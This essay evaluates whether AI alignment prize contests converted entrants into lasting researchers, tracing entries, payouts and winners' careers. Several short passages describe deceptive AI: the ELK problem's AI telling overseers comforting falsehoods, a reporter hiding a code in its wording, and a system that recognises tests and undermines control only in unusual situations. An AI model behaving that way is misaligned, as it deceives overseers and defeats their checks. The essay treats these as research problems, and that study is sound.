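# Do AI alignment prizes produce lasting researchers?

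## The contests and the case for expecting them to recruit

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding answers and actions that look right, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so what a system learns can differ from what its developers had in mind. Some alignment researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, while others experiment on working models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, supports work at Stanford by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make training more predictable so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour.

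Since 2017 several groups have offered cash for written ideas on alignment, partly in the hope that entrants would take up the work as a career. Most of the evidence on whether they did comes from three contests.

The AI Alignment Prize came first. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it without an organisation behind them, using money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They first offered $5,000 for newly published work with novel ideas about alignment, which could be any length and technical, philosophical or strategic (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017). After receiving more than 40 entries, they and Christiano tripled the prize money to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement*, 2018). The second round drew 37 entries and also paid $15,000 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). Twelve people entered the third, which paid $10,000. In January 2019, Mowshowitz and Slepnev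 paid $20,000 for the best of the ten entries to the fourth and last round (*Announcement*). The four rounds paid $60,000 in total. The summary page on LessWrong, the forum that carried the announcements, mistakenly gives the total as $50,000 (*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*), but the four sums it lists also add up to $60,000.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano later founded, ran the richest of the three contests in early 2022. (ARC is unrelated to the ARC Prize for the ARC-AGI benchmark.) The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI to report truthfully what it knows, even where humans cannot check. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to show it still in place, the AI may know about the theft while the people watching do not. An AI trained on those people's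 judgements could then learn to tell them what they would believe anyway. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new one defeated it. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

The AI Alignment Awards, funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posed two narrower questions. One concerned goal misgeneralisation, where an AI keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, or how to build a capable AI that does not resist being switched off. In November 2022 the organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be far smaller. They later moved the deadline from March to May 2023. The largest prize they paid was $16,000.

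| | AI Alignment Prize | ELK prize | AI Alignment Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2017 to December 2018, in four rounds | January to February 2022 | November 2022 to May 2023 |
| Question | Any novel idea about alignment | How to train an AI to report truthfully what it knows | How to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation; how to keep an AI open to shutdown |
| Entries | Over 40, then 37, 12 and 10 | 197 | 118 |
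| Awards | 17 prizes of $1,000–7,500 | 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000; 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 | 7 prizes of $5,000–16,000; honourable mentions of $1,000 (five by the organisers' count, though they list six) |
| Money paid | $60,000 | $274,000 | $66,000–67,000 |
| Stated aim | "More and better work" on alignment | Help people understand the problem well enough to contribute | Find promising researchers, raise awareness, make progress on both questions |

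### What the organisers wanted

Mowshowitz and Slepnev asked for work and did not mention careers, although they told the unsuccessful entrants of the second round that "your participation is the whole point". A major purpose of ARC's contest, by contrast, was to get more people to the point where they could contribute, so its rules invited "dumb" questions and allowed prizes for ideas ARC had already considered. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board who urged others to enter, said more bluntly that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. *We Should Run More EA Contests*, a forum post written for the effective altruism (EA) movement, makes the same guess.

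The aim of the Alignment Awards is harder to classify. Much of the announcement is about awareness and new proposals, but it also calls readers who have never done alignment research "our main target audience". Of the three contests, this one appealed most explicitly to newcomers. ALTER, a research organisation, tied money to employment more directly by offering a $50,000 prize, which closed in October 2023, and the possibility of a research post for the winners. The prize was for work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme whose description had won Vanessa Kosoy the third round of the Alignment Prize.

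Palisade Research ran a bounty in August and September 2025 to buy examples of AI systems misbehaving, not to recruit researchers. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards.

### Counting researchers instead of entries

A contest can succeed for its organiser without enlarging the field. If ARC had used its contest to hire someone who already worked on alignment elsewhere, it would have filled a vacancy but added no one to the field.

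Conversion happens when an entrant who was not working on alignment goes on to do so for years. Some converts would have found their way in without any contest, and for them the contest brought at most a speed-up: they entered sooner. The others are counterfactual researchers, people the field would otherwise not have had. ("Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened without the contest.) The yield of a contest is the number of counterfactual researchers it produces, set against its cost in money and time. That number is a product of four terms:

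counterfactual researchers = entrants × share new to the field × share of those who stay × share of those who would not have come otherwise

Each share applies only to the people left from the step before. In a hypothetical contest with 150 entrants, 40% are new to the field, which leaves 60 people. If a tenth of them stay, and a third of those who stay would not have entered the field otherwise, the contest has produced two counterfactual researchers. A second hypothetical contest has only 40 entrants, of whom 30 are new. If six stay and four of them would not have entered the field otherwise, this contest has produced twice as many counterfactual researchers from about a quarter of the entrants.

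This formula assigns no value to bringing people into the field sooner, which is a little harsh. In the larger contest, four converts would have joined anyway. If each joined six months early, the field gained two years of work, which is worth something, though much less than two careers.

The number of entries measures only the first term, and not very well. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* counts 30 proposals from 25 people. The 25 included Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if his seat on the board had not made him ineligible. The final list of ELK winners includes Abram Demski, who had already shared a first prize in the last round of the Alignment Prize. In that prize's first round, four of the six winners came from two institutes that already studied risks from advanced AI. Winners are not a representative sample of entrants, and newcomers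 were probably more common among those who lost, but a total count still doesn't separate newcomers from people already in the field.

The contests also took very different amounts of effort to enter. The Alignment Awards asked for 500 words. Entrants to the ELK contest first had to work through a dense technical report, and *We Should Run More EA Contests* estimated that getting a first taste of the subject took about 30 hours. An easier contest draws more people, but entering it is weaker evidence that someone will stay, so organisers can raise the first term of the formula while lowering the third.

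Nobody can observe the fourth term directly. Organisers could ask entrants about it, but asking gives them an incentive to misreport. The second round's first prize went to a 67-page paper that was already under way, and a reader commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement asked what the money had achieved. A reply from the funder's side warned that if only work that would not have happened without the prize could win, every winner would have to make their work look that way, and the truth would become harder to find. The exchange was about papers, but the same problem applies to careers.

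### Why a prize might recruit

The basic argument for prizes is that they let anyone audition. Peter Wildeford, a researcher who was sceptical of the many prizes then running in effective altruism, observes in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (2022) that funders find it easier to judge finished work than promises, and that they pay only for what they like. People whose talent no one would have spotted beforehand get a chance to show it. Winners can also list the prize on their CV. For someone with no record in alignment, this may matter more than the prize money, since it can later help them get a fellowship or a job.

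Contests also help entrants find out whether the research suits them. In 2022, a person wondering this about theoretical alignment research faced a scattered literature of uneven quality, with no obvious place to begin. The ELK contest offered one defined problem in one document. *We Should Run More EA Contests* emphasizes this benefit, and I think it is right to do so if the alternative is leaving a job or a degree to find out. But a good test of fit also helps some people decide against the field, and a count of recruits leaves out that benefit.

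Julian Hazell made the claim about conversion directly in a comment on Wildeford's post, saying that computer scientists who would otherwise be doing other things might do some alignment work for a prize. He offered this as plausible but gave no example. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction market Manifold, gave one from publishing. In an August 2026 comment on *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), Chen called prizes "great at surfacing talent" and recalled an essay competition that Manifold ran with the newsletter ChinaTalk, which he thought had ended with ChinaTalk hiring the winner as an editor. The example carries over only in part, because a short alignment proposal is much less representative of years of research than an essay is of what an editor works on.

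### Why it might not

Money is the most obvious obstacle. Wildeford argues that prizes are often too small given the chance of losing, that people sensibly avoid gambling with their own finances, and that many could not afford to work unpaid in the meantime even if the odds were good. The three contests support his argument. The average payout per entry was about $1,400 for ELK and roughly $600 for each of the other two. For 30 hours of work, $1,400 is about $46 an hour, which is decent pay for a student. For three months of full-time work, it is less than $3 an hour, and about 70% of ELK proposals won nothing. Sums this small can pay for a newcomer's first look at the field but can't support them through the months that follow. A researcher who already has a salary can enter at little risk, so the incentive favours the people a recruiting contest least needs to attract.

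Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran into the same difficulty in autumn 2022, when it briefly studied a far larger alignment prize, worth tens of millions of dollars or more. It noted that a salary secures something close to full-time work, whereas a contest might secure "ten hours of optional attention" that may or may not lead further. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the study's author, doubted that more money would solve this. She argued that established computer scientists already earn well and give something up by changing direction, and that those who would switch for money may not be the best researchers.

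Concern for reputation can deter people from entering a contest or attract them to it. One reader of Wildeford's post worried more about publishing something poor than about losing, and was more willing to enter when few people would see the attempt. Another replied that people with little reputation to lose might see status as the main reward. If so, public contests should suit beginners better than established scientists.

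Unclear criteria harm contests in a different way. Wildeford writes that organisers can believe they have explained what they want when they have not. When the AI Alignment Awards launched, a reader found that the website and the official rules gave different word limits, judges and deadlines, because the organisers had posted an old version of the rules. Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, raised a more serious objection in a comment on the announcement. He expected that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle of alignment researchers would look "pretty fishy to established researchers". The organisers replied that they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers, and that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough to grade answers precisely.

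The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a clearer test but still struggled to apply it. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to standards that shifted between the two halves of the contest, and cautioned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. This weakens the contest as an audition, because a newcomer who hears nothing back cannot tell whether to try again or do something else.

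In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney argues that a prize works best when a solution is easy to verify, as a mathematical proof can be. He is pessimistic that anyone can describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. A panel of experts can judge instead, but entrants may then learn to please the panel. These problems are a stronger objection to using prizes to buy solutions than to using them to find people, because judges can recognise promise in someone whose proposal fails. ARC's judges awarded money to dozens of proposals that did not solve ELK.

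Contests can also draw people away from more useful work. The first commenter on *We Should Run More EA Contests* described feeling obliged to "buy a raffle ticket" in a creative-writing contest, spending a few hours on an entry and then missing the deadline. The commenter suggested running narrower contests that require specialised skills, so that fewer people already doing valuable work would be tempted to enter. Delaney adds that prizes discourage collaboration, because sharing an early result helps a rival. That seems a particular drawback for beginners, who have the most to gain from working with others.

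Chen accepts much of this. Since 2022, however, he has become less enthusiastic about essay prizes, though he would still experiment with prizes in general. He thinks their admirers overrate the prize money and underrate the work of getting good people to enter, which includes approaching them individually, making it easy to take part, and answering quickly. In his view, the book-review contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten finds good writers, while Open Philanthropy's essay prizes disappointed him despite paying much more. All three alignment contests did some of what he recommends. Mowshowitz and Slepnev sent comments on early entries, ARC offered to look at rough outlines by email, and the Alignment Awards supplied a ready-made message for readers to forward to student groups and clever friends. If Chen is right, these efforts did more to recruit researchers than the difference in prize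 money between $60,000 and $274,000.

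## What organisers and entrants said afterwards

In January 2018 Mowshowitz and Slepnev called the AI Alignment Prize a success and said its first round had brought in more good work than they had "dared to hope for". A year later they closed it. They still thought it had prompted a lot of good work, but entries had fallen in every round and they saw no point in continuing in the same form.

Slepnev came up with the idea of closing the prize and explained why in the comments. He said novelty had drawn people to the first two rounds and then worn off. The prize offered little money or prestige, and he doubted that anyone would do good safety work "just for a chance at 5K dollars". He thought prestige attracted people more than money did, but it depended on the number of entries, so each drop in entries made another more likely. Ten times the money might have reversed the decline, but he expected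 it to attract mostly bad entries. He admitted that his main reason for stopping was that a project without growth is no fun to run, and he had no good ideas for making this one grow.

One reader thought Slepnev was giving up too early. The reader argued that fewer entries meant better odds for each entrant, so the number of entries should settle somewhere above zero, and that the organisers could always stop if a round produced nothing worth rewarding. The odds did improve, with the average payout per entry rising from less than $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth. But the third round drew 12 entries in less than three months and the fourth drew ten in five and a half, so entries per month fell by more than half even as the average payout more than doubled. This fits Slepnev's view that money was not the main attraction, though four rounds are limited evidence.

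Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons from the prize within a month and asked people to pester him if he didn't. Readers posted several reminders, and one reader later looked through his posts and didn't find the write-up. It seems never to have appeared, so the comment thread is the closest thing to a review of the prize.

### Who won and who gave up

The most useful comments came from people who had entered or had thought about it. One entrant suggested that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research did so early on, then became discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. This entrant had felt the same way in the second round. The figure of 30 is the number of entries in the first round minus the number in the fourth, which counts everyone who stopped entering as a newcomer. Entries could also have fallen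 because established researchers had no more finished work to submit.

The prize did discourage some people. Another commenter had dismissed it, believing that most winners would be established people who would have done the work anyway. A third reader had the same impression but hadn't felt like part of the intended audience.

A LessWrong staff member looked through the winners and could not find one with a full-time project outside alignment. As far as the staff member could tell, every winner either already worked on alignment or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. The staff member had not entered because they had a job and a winning entry would have taken about a month.

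Alexander Turner, one of the winners, replied that he had been doing research on computational molecule design and finishing his coursework during the third round. His idea, called whitelisting, was to limit an AI's side effects by allowing it to make only approved kinds of change to the world. He developed it in his spare time, working perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower and when he was bored in class. A follow-up piece on what seemed to be the idea's worst flaw took about 13 hours, including five spent making it look nice.

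Turner's case shows that someone with other work to do could win. It is weaker evidence that the prize brought anyone into the field, because he was already trying to enter it. He had developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

The clearest example of the prize making a difference came from Vanessa Kosoy, who said that without it she would probably not have written her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish work without substantial theorems, but the prize seemed a suitable place for it. Looking back, she thought the essay had been worth her time regardless of the prize. But Kosoy already had a research agenda, so the prize did not bring a new researcher into the field. Another commenter had considered writing more to try to win the money but did not.

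Comments like these are good evidence about motives. They show that the prize put off some people it might have recruited, and that it probably caused at least one piece of work. They can't show what share of entrants became lasting researchers, because only a handful of people described their experience, and anyone who had lost interest in alignment by January 2019 was unlikely to be reading the thread. One commenter suggested surveying the applicants, which would have helped. In autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities still listed the success of existing safety prizes among the things funders needed to know more about. It also left open who would enter an alignment contest but not otherwise do alignment research.

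### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

The complaint about winners who needed no encouragement had also come up after the second round, when a reader objected to rewarding a long paper that was already under way. One commenter thought it worth spending an hour or two looking for a way to reward work that would not otherwise exist, and simply rewarding quality if nobody found one. Adding explicit rules also met opposition, on the grounds that entrants would learn to satisfy the rules and lose sight of their purpose. Another reply described a future in which good alignment work reliably attracts funding and the people who do it have plenty of money. If that is the goal, paying for work that would have happened anyway is not necessarily a waste.

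A commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's closing announcement also argued for patience. The commenter conceded that giving prizes to leading researchers for work they would have done anyway wastes money at first, but said the aim is to change what other people expect. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, they will win the early rounds. Promising outsiders will work to catch up only when they believe the prizes will continue, and that could easily take more than a year. The commenter therefore thought organisers should commit in advance to keep paying, but admitted that this was expensive "in terms of both money and trust".

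I find this plausible, but none of the three contests tested it. The Alignment Prize lasted 14 months, and its organisers renewed it one round at a time. The other two contests ran once.

Other readers proposed different designs. One wondered whether prizes would work if they paid out regularly enough for a productive researcher to live on. A second proposal was to split the prize in two. One half would be a conventional honour, meant to raise the field's prestige. The other would pay whenever a good enough piece of work arrived, minus any salary or grant the researcher had already received for it. That deduction would deal with the problem of established researchers taking the money, but organisers would have to ask every winner about their income.

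Slepnev came to think that a prize for the best work was the wrong approach. Turner's account reminded him that he had started by thinking about alignment for fun in his spare time, and he concluded that the money would do more good if it helped more people get started. He wrote that beginners "need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes" and suggested something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

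Money might not buy much mentoring, however. One commenter argued that senior researchers were the field's scarcest resource and that paying them to mentor would take them away from research. The commenter thought it would be better to mentor people in teams, let beginners help each other, and borrow mentors from other fields to teach general research skills. Another believed that most people who could mentor were already doing so. Yet one reader in the same thread offered about four hours of mentoring a week, especially to newcomers interested in the learning-theoretic agenda, and did not know how to reach them.

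### ELK

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was happier with its contest. The number and quality of the proposals surprised it, and several contained arguments or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the entrants converged more than it had expected. When ARC sorted the winning proposals by approach, 16 of the 29 listings fell under one heading.

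Those 16 proposals would all reward the reporter, the part of the AI system that answers people's questions, for answers that a second AI found useful. The entrants hoped that true answers would be the most useful. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words. The second AI could get the information it needs from the code, while the human reads a comforting falsehood. ARC gave full prizes to versions that blocked the simplest codes and could fail only if the reporter found a subtler one.

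So much overlap was disappointing for anyone hoping to buy new ideas, but more encouraging for recruitment. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mentioned in the comments on its results that ARC had been working on the problem for about nine months. Dozens of entrants reached some of the same ideas within weeks. They had ARC's own report to start from, and some were experienced researchers, so the comparison slightly overstates their ability. Still, the contest must have attracted some people with aptitude.

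A few entrants also got detailed criticism of their work. One argued in the comments that ARC had listed their proposal under a counterexample that did not apply to it. ARC first moved the proposal to a different heading, then conceded that it might have misunderstood, and finally realised that it had been looking at another submission by the same person. By then it agreed that the approach looked more promising than some others, and it was sketching a new counterexample. This exchange comes close to the mentoring that Slepnev wanted, but the entrant had already won a prize and was willing to argue. Another entrant, who had concluded that their own proposal was "simply not useful, apparently", was still asking where it had gone wrong.

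One entrant who later reviewed the contest wrote that many junior researchers had used ELK to test whether the work suited them, and guessed that between 100 and 500 people had engaged with the problem. The entrant also described a friend who entered the field sooner because of the contest. This friend would not count as an additional researcher, since the contest only sped up their entry. The wide range of the guess makes it hard to work out what share of those who tried the problem went any further.

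It is unclear whether ARC found the staff Karnofsky said it was looking for. ARC did not mention hiring when it announced the results, and it does not appear to have published a hiring figure since. One prize-winner, Jacob Hilton, now works there, but that alone doesn't show that the contest led to his job.

### ARC's return to prizes in 2026

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a very different kind of contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many inputs and averaging the results, but halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. ARC hopes for "white-box" methods that calculate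 the answer from the weights and are more accurate for the same amount of computation.

This matters for alignment because sampling could miss rare but dangerous behaviour. A highly intelligent system might undermine human control only in unusual situations, and might recognise the situations testers set up to tempt it. If researchers could calculate such a system's behaviour from its weights, they would not have to wait for it to misbehave in a test. ARC has started with networks with random weights, because trained ones are much harder to analyse.

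AIcrowd, a platform for programming competitions, hosts the contest. It explains that a program scores each algorithm by its squared error within a fixed computing budget, and that the final ranking depends on networks no contestant has seen. This removes most of the imprecise judgement that caused problems in the ELK contest, but a precise score can tempt contestants to cheat. ARC warned at the start that contestants could trick the tool that counts their computation, and the second phase prohibits any calculation outside that tool.

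The prizes total $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for the second, half of which goes to the best score. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but the leading methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers responded by making the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which suits ARC's own approach better. Entries closed on 17 October. A contestant who asked about payment expected the winners to be announced on 15 November, but no list seems to be public yet.

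The Alignment Research Center says it wants the contest to produce better algorithms and show how much progress language models can make on a problem with a clear score, and does not list recruitment as an aim. Contestants may use these models as much as they like and do not have to understand the code they submit, so a high score is weaker evidence of a person's own ability than an ELK prize was. The prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second, is better evidence than a high score. According to the center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the judges are looking for methods that improve their understanding, and are less interested in opaque code optimised by a language model.

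ARC also said its earlier prizes had been either "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", without saying which description fitted ELK. "Pedagogical" seems likelier, given how much of its own time ARC was spending on ELK in 2022. If so, ARC ran that contest largely to teach people about its research, and ran another four years later to get some of the research done.

### Objections to the AI Alignment Awards

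The AI Alignment Awards drew criticism as soon as the organisers announced them. One commenter questioned the choice of judges, saying that plenty of people understood alignment very well and had stronger credentials in machine learning, and offered to suggest some. Sam Bowman, who had warned that the contest would look suspicious to established researchers, thought the judging would probably be fair and the contest might produce good work. But he expected it to also raise doubts about how the AI safety community handles money and about its ties to mainstream research, which would offset a good part of the benefit.

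The organisers replied that established researchers were not their main audience. This answers only part of the criticism, because newcomers who hope to study or work with established researchers need to impress them, and a prize helps less if those researchers distrust the people who awarded it.

Experience with other safety prizes suggests that newcomers may also care how a contest looks to people outside the field. Oliver Zhang told Rethink Priorities that participation in the Center for AI Safety's earlier contests had depended heavily on whether the topic belonged to mainstream research. Rethink Priorities took this as a reason to delay any very large prize until a well-cited paper had set out the problem formally. The Alignment Awards went ahead with two questions, although the organisers acknowledged that nobody had yet defined them precisely enough to grade the answers.

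## What became of the winners

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up of entrants to any of the three contests. The best substitute is the organisers' lists of winners, which name 52 people who won or shared a cash prize, excluding honourable mentions. This count also leaves out an ELK winner who asked to stay anonymous, and Karnofsky and Ethan Perez, who earned credit but took no money. Perez was on a winning team in the Alignment Awards, and the organisers divided the team's prize among his three teammates.

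Six people won in more than one contest or in more than one round of the Alignment Prize, so there were fewer winners than the number of prizes suggests. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won the Alignment Prize three times and Alexander Turner won it twice, so the three won or shared eight of its 17 awards. Abram Demski and John Maxwell each won both an Alignment Prize and an ELK prize. Thane Ruthenis won an ELK prize in 2022 and $11,000 from the Alignment Awards in 2023.

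A second win is some evidence of lasting interest. When Maxwell won his first prize in January 2018, Mowshowitz and Slepnev listed him as unaffiliated and said they were not fans of his overall proposal. He won again four years later. But neither his record nor Ruthenis's shows whether alignment had become a career or remained a hobby.

The table counts each person once, under the contest they first won. "Already in the field" means the person held a position at an organisation studying risks from advanced AI, or had already worked on alignment. "Unknown" means not established, and does not imply that the person left.

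| First prize | People | Already in the field | Main work elsewhere | Unknown | On alignment in 2025–2026 | Unknown in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 14 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| ELK prize | 30 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 2 | 28 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 52 | 9 | 2 | 41 | 3 | 49 |

Because the status of so many winners is unknown, the share who were already in the field could be anywhere from 17% to 96%, though it is probably well above the minimum. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who shared an ELK prize, were probably established alignment researchers when they won, though the table counts them as unknown. Beth Barnes, another ELK winner, was probably established too. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she worked at the AI developer OpenAI and later became head of research at METR, which evaluates AI systems. It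 is unclear which post she held in early 2022.

The answer is firmer for the Alignment Prize. At least eight of its 14 winners were already in the field, so it can have recruited at most six. One of those six, Alex Mennen, said he came up with one of his winning ideas at a summer programme on AI in 2017, before the prize existed.

### Winners who were already in the field

Established researchers also took most of the money in the first two rounds of the Alignment Prize. Of the $30,000 that Mowshowitz and Slepnev paid out, $25,000 went to people with posts at research institutes. In the second round, the only unaffiliated winner received $1,000 of the $15,000. That round's first prize went to Tom Everitt, who was at both the Australian National University and DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In May 2018 they published a survey of the field (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, *AGI Safety Literature Review*,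 2018). The next three prizes went to Garrabrant, Stuart Armstrong and Kosoy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) identified them in its newsletter as one of its research fellows and two of its associates.

The prize still made a difference to Garrabrant. He won the first round with a post about what goes wrong when people optimise a stand-in for their real goal. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement, he said he probably would not have finished it without the prize, because a draft about a fifth finished had sat in a folder for months. He also thought writing it had started him publishing regularly and led to his later posts. This is one of the few direct statements from a winner about a lasting effect. By his account, though, the prize led an existing researcher to publish more, which is worth paying for but does not add anyone to the field.

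Ryan Carey won $2,500 in the last round for an entry on corrigibility, or how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He was still working on the problem more than four years later, when he commented on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023). He congratulated the new winners and pointed them to a paper he was about to present, which argued that corrigibility was not quite the right target for a guarantee of safety. It is unclear whether Carey already worked on alignment before his prize, so his case doesn't show whether the prize led to his lasting commitment.

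### Jacob Hilton and ARC's vacancy

Jacob Hilton's career is the best evidence that the ELK contest helped ARC find staff. He won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. In early 2022, ARC's research staff were Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and it hoped to hire one or two more (Alignment Research Center, *ARC is hiring!*). By June 2023, Hilton had joined them as the third permanent member of its theory team (Alignment Research Center, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*). He later became executive director. Christiano returned to that post in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

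Hilton had already worked in the field, however. His doctorate is in set theory, but before joining ARC he had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, on how their performance changes with scale, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside them (MATS, *Jacob Hilton*). His forum profile, *Jacob Hilton*, includes a post on algorithmic probability from April 2017 and an essay on truthful language models as practice for aligning more powerful systems. He published the essay on 17 January 2022, three days after the cut-off for the first batch of ELK proposals.

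Hilton does not appear to have said publicly whether the contest led to his job. If it did, the $15,000 could have been very well spent from ARC's point of view, but his case would not count as a conversion.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't rely on contests to fill its later vacancies either. In 2023 it asked applicants to take a three-hour test, have a phone call and spend a day at its office. It also offered visits of one to three months, and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. It was open to mathematicians and computer scientists who had never worked on alignment. Of the five full-time researchers now listed on ARC's website, only Hilton is among the named ELK winners.

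### Two students who changed subject

Turner and Sam Marks look more like recruits, because both were studying something else when they first won. Turner, who was researching molecule design in 2018, is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, according to his profile. ML Anthology's *Turner, Alexander Matt* lists papers by him at two major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. He has also mentored through MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors.

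The prize was only one of Turner's routes into the field. He had developed his first winning idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and he had finished an internship there by the time he won his second prize in January 2019 (CHAI, 2019). The money and recognition may have encouraged him to continue, but he has not said that they changed his direction. The prize seems more likely to have sped up his entry into the field than to have caused it.

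Marks is the strongest candidate for someone a prize drew into alignment research. He won $20,000, the largest award in the first batch of ELK prizes, while a doctoral student at Harvard. His doctorate was in pure mathematics, on p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, according to his university page, *Samuel Marks*. These subjects have no obvious connection with AI.

Marks's proposal also stood out, with its own heading in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) results, where most winning proposals shared one approach. He proposed that an AI's answers should not change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief repeatedly steals the diamond and covers the camera with a false picture, working faster each time until the camera misses the switch. An AI that reports what people would believe then suddenly changes its answer from "stolen" to "safe", while an honest AI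 keeps answering "stolen". Training could therefore penalise sudden changes. ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Honest answers could then change abruptly too.

That summer Marks joined MATS's first full-scale programme, which lasted 13 weeks. He finished his doctorate in May 2023 and took a research post at Northeastern University, studying the inner workings of language models. He now leads the Cognitive Oversight team at the AI developer Anthropic, according to MATS's page *Sam Marks*. His work has stayed close to the subject of the contest. The posts on his forum profile, *Sam Marks*, from October and November 2025 include one on extracting secret knowledge from language models and another on detecting their lies.

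Marks entered the contest as an outsider, won, got a fellowship and built a career on the same problem. This sequence fits the case for prizes almost perfectly, but it does not show that the contest caused the career. He was interested enough in alignment to work through ARC's report, and he might have applied to MATS anyway. Even if the prize helped him get in, 13 weeks of supervised research may have mattered more than the contest. He does not appear to have said publicly whether the contest or the fellowship changed his plans.

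### Why winners are a poor guide to entrants

Judges choose winners for their ability, and people rarely do well in a technical contest without prior interest in the subject. Scott Viteri won $10,000 in the first batch of ELK prizes, but he had been discussing the problem before the contest opened. In the comments on the first-round results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a researcher who had won an earlier ARC prize estimated that he would have been about half as likely to come up with his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Viteri. He suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money, and believed it had done so.

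Counting the people who work on AI safety after a course can overstate the course's effect, because some already wanted to enter the field. Of the 342 people who took BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course in 2022, 18 already worked on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that this number had risen to 123. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot Impact believes that most of the other 20 would not be working in it without the course, but even that may be generous, since it was judging its own work.

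BlueDot Impact could separate these groups because it had asked applicants about their plans in advance. The contest organisers do not appear to have recorded anything similar. If the eight Alignment Prize winners who were already in the field all still work on alignment, then at least 57% of the prize's winners have stayed, but the prize did not bring any of those eight into the field.

Looking only at winners can also hide effects on everyone else. An entrant who won nothing in the first ELK batch described spending a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends, but had learned some basics of modern machine learning along the way. The friend who seems to have entered the field sooner because of ELK is also not among the winners ARC named. She came to Berkeley to work on the problem, moved there, and later became a research resident at Anthropic.

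A reader of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's first results said the prize had prompted them to put real effort into alignment. The reader was confident that money was not the reason, and guessed that the prize made serious researchers seem to want help from amateurs. It also helped that the reader had once argued with one of the winners and thought of that person as an equal. If this reader went on to a career in alignment, a list of winners may not show it.

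Winners who leave the field are harder to find than those who stay, because a researcher at a well-known laboratory has a staff page and recent papers, while someone who has gone back to ordinary software work may have neither. Web pages can also be out of date. Marks's Harvard page still describes him as a researcher at Northeastern, and MATS still lists Hilton as ARC's executive director. A similarly outdated page could make someone who left the field years ago appear to still be in it.

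The field was also growing quickly while the later contests ran. Someone who became curious about alignment in 2022 could enter the ELK contest in January, take BlueDot Impact's course and apply to MATS for the summer. A person who did all three and stayed would count as a success for each, although the field gained only one researcher.

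## Fellowships and prizes in other fields as comparisons

Someone who wants to move into alignment research can also apply for a fellowship, a selective programme that pays participants for weeks or months of research, usually under a mentor. MATS, which Sam Marks joined a few months after winning his ELK prize, is the largest. For autumn 2026, MATS offered ten weeks of research with a mentor, a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. About 2,200 people applied to the preceding summer programme, and MATS made roughly 120 offers.

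MATS fellows have an income from the start, so Wildeford's objection that many people can't afford to gamble on a prize doesn't apply to them. They also get much more practice than a contest would give them. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 participants in one 2025 programme went on to a six-month extension.

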